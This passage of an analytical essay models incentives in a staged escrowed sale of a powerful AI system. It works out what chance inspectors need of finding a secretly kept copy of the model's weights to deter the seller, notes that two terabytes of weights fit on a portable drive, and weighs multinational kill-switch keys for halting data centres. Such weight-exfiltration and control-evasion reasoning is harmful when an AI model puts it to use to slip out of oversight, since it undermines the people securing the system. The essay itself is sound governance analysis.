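Step 4 is the weakest. Suppose the files and the last data centre are worth $15 billion to her by then. She will hand them over if 30*p* is more than 15, so a doubt that arises during the transfer could make her stop. Paying her more beforehand would not solve this. If she received $35 billion before step 4 and only $15 billion afterwards, she would sign more readily but would have nothing to gain by finishing.

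She might also hand over the files and keep a copy. Suppose a secret copy is worth $15 billion to her as well, and that if inspectors find it she loses both the copy and the money in escrow. To deter her, the chance of discovery, *d*, must satisfy

d ≥ 15/(15 + 30p).

If she fully trusts the escrow, *d* must be at least 33% to deter her from cheating. If she doubts the buyer's honesty and gives the escrow only a two-thirds chance of paying, she has less to lose by cheating, so *d* must be at least 43%.

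Even a 33% chance of finding a hidden copy may be more than inspectors can manage. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. If inspectors had only a 10% chance of finding it, the buyer would have to hold $135 billion in escrow to deter her from keeping it. Making the copy less useful would be more practical, by tracking large purchases of computing hardware and continuing the payments until newer systems have overtaken it. With $30 billion in escrow and a 10% chance of discovery, she has no reason to keep a copy worth less than about $3.3 billion to her. But if the files alone could restore a decisive advantage, they would be worth far more to her than the money in escrow, and she would not complete step 4.

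The buyer also becomes more dangerous at step 4, because it may then be able to force the banks to return the money, and the seller's immunity cannot be placed in escrow. Bostrom's keys offer some protection. Seven countries could hold them, and any three could halt the data centres if the buyer broke its word. But those three governments would have to switch off a system that was useful to them to protect one wealthy foreign seller.
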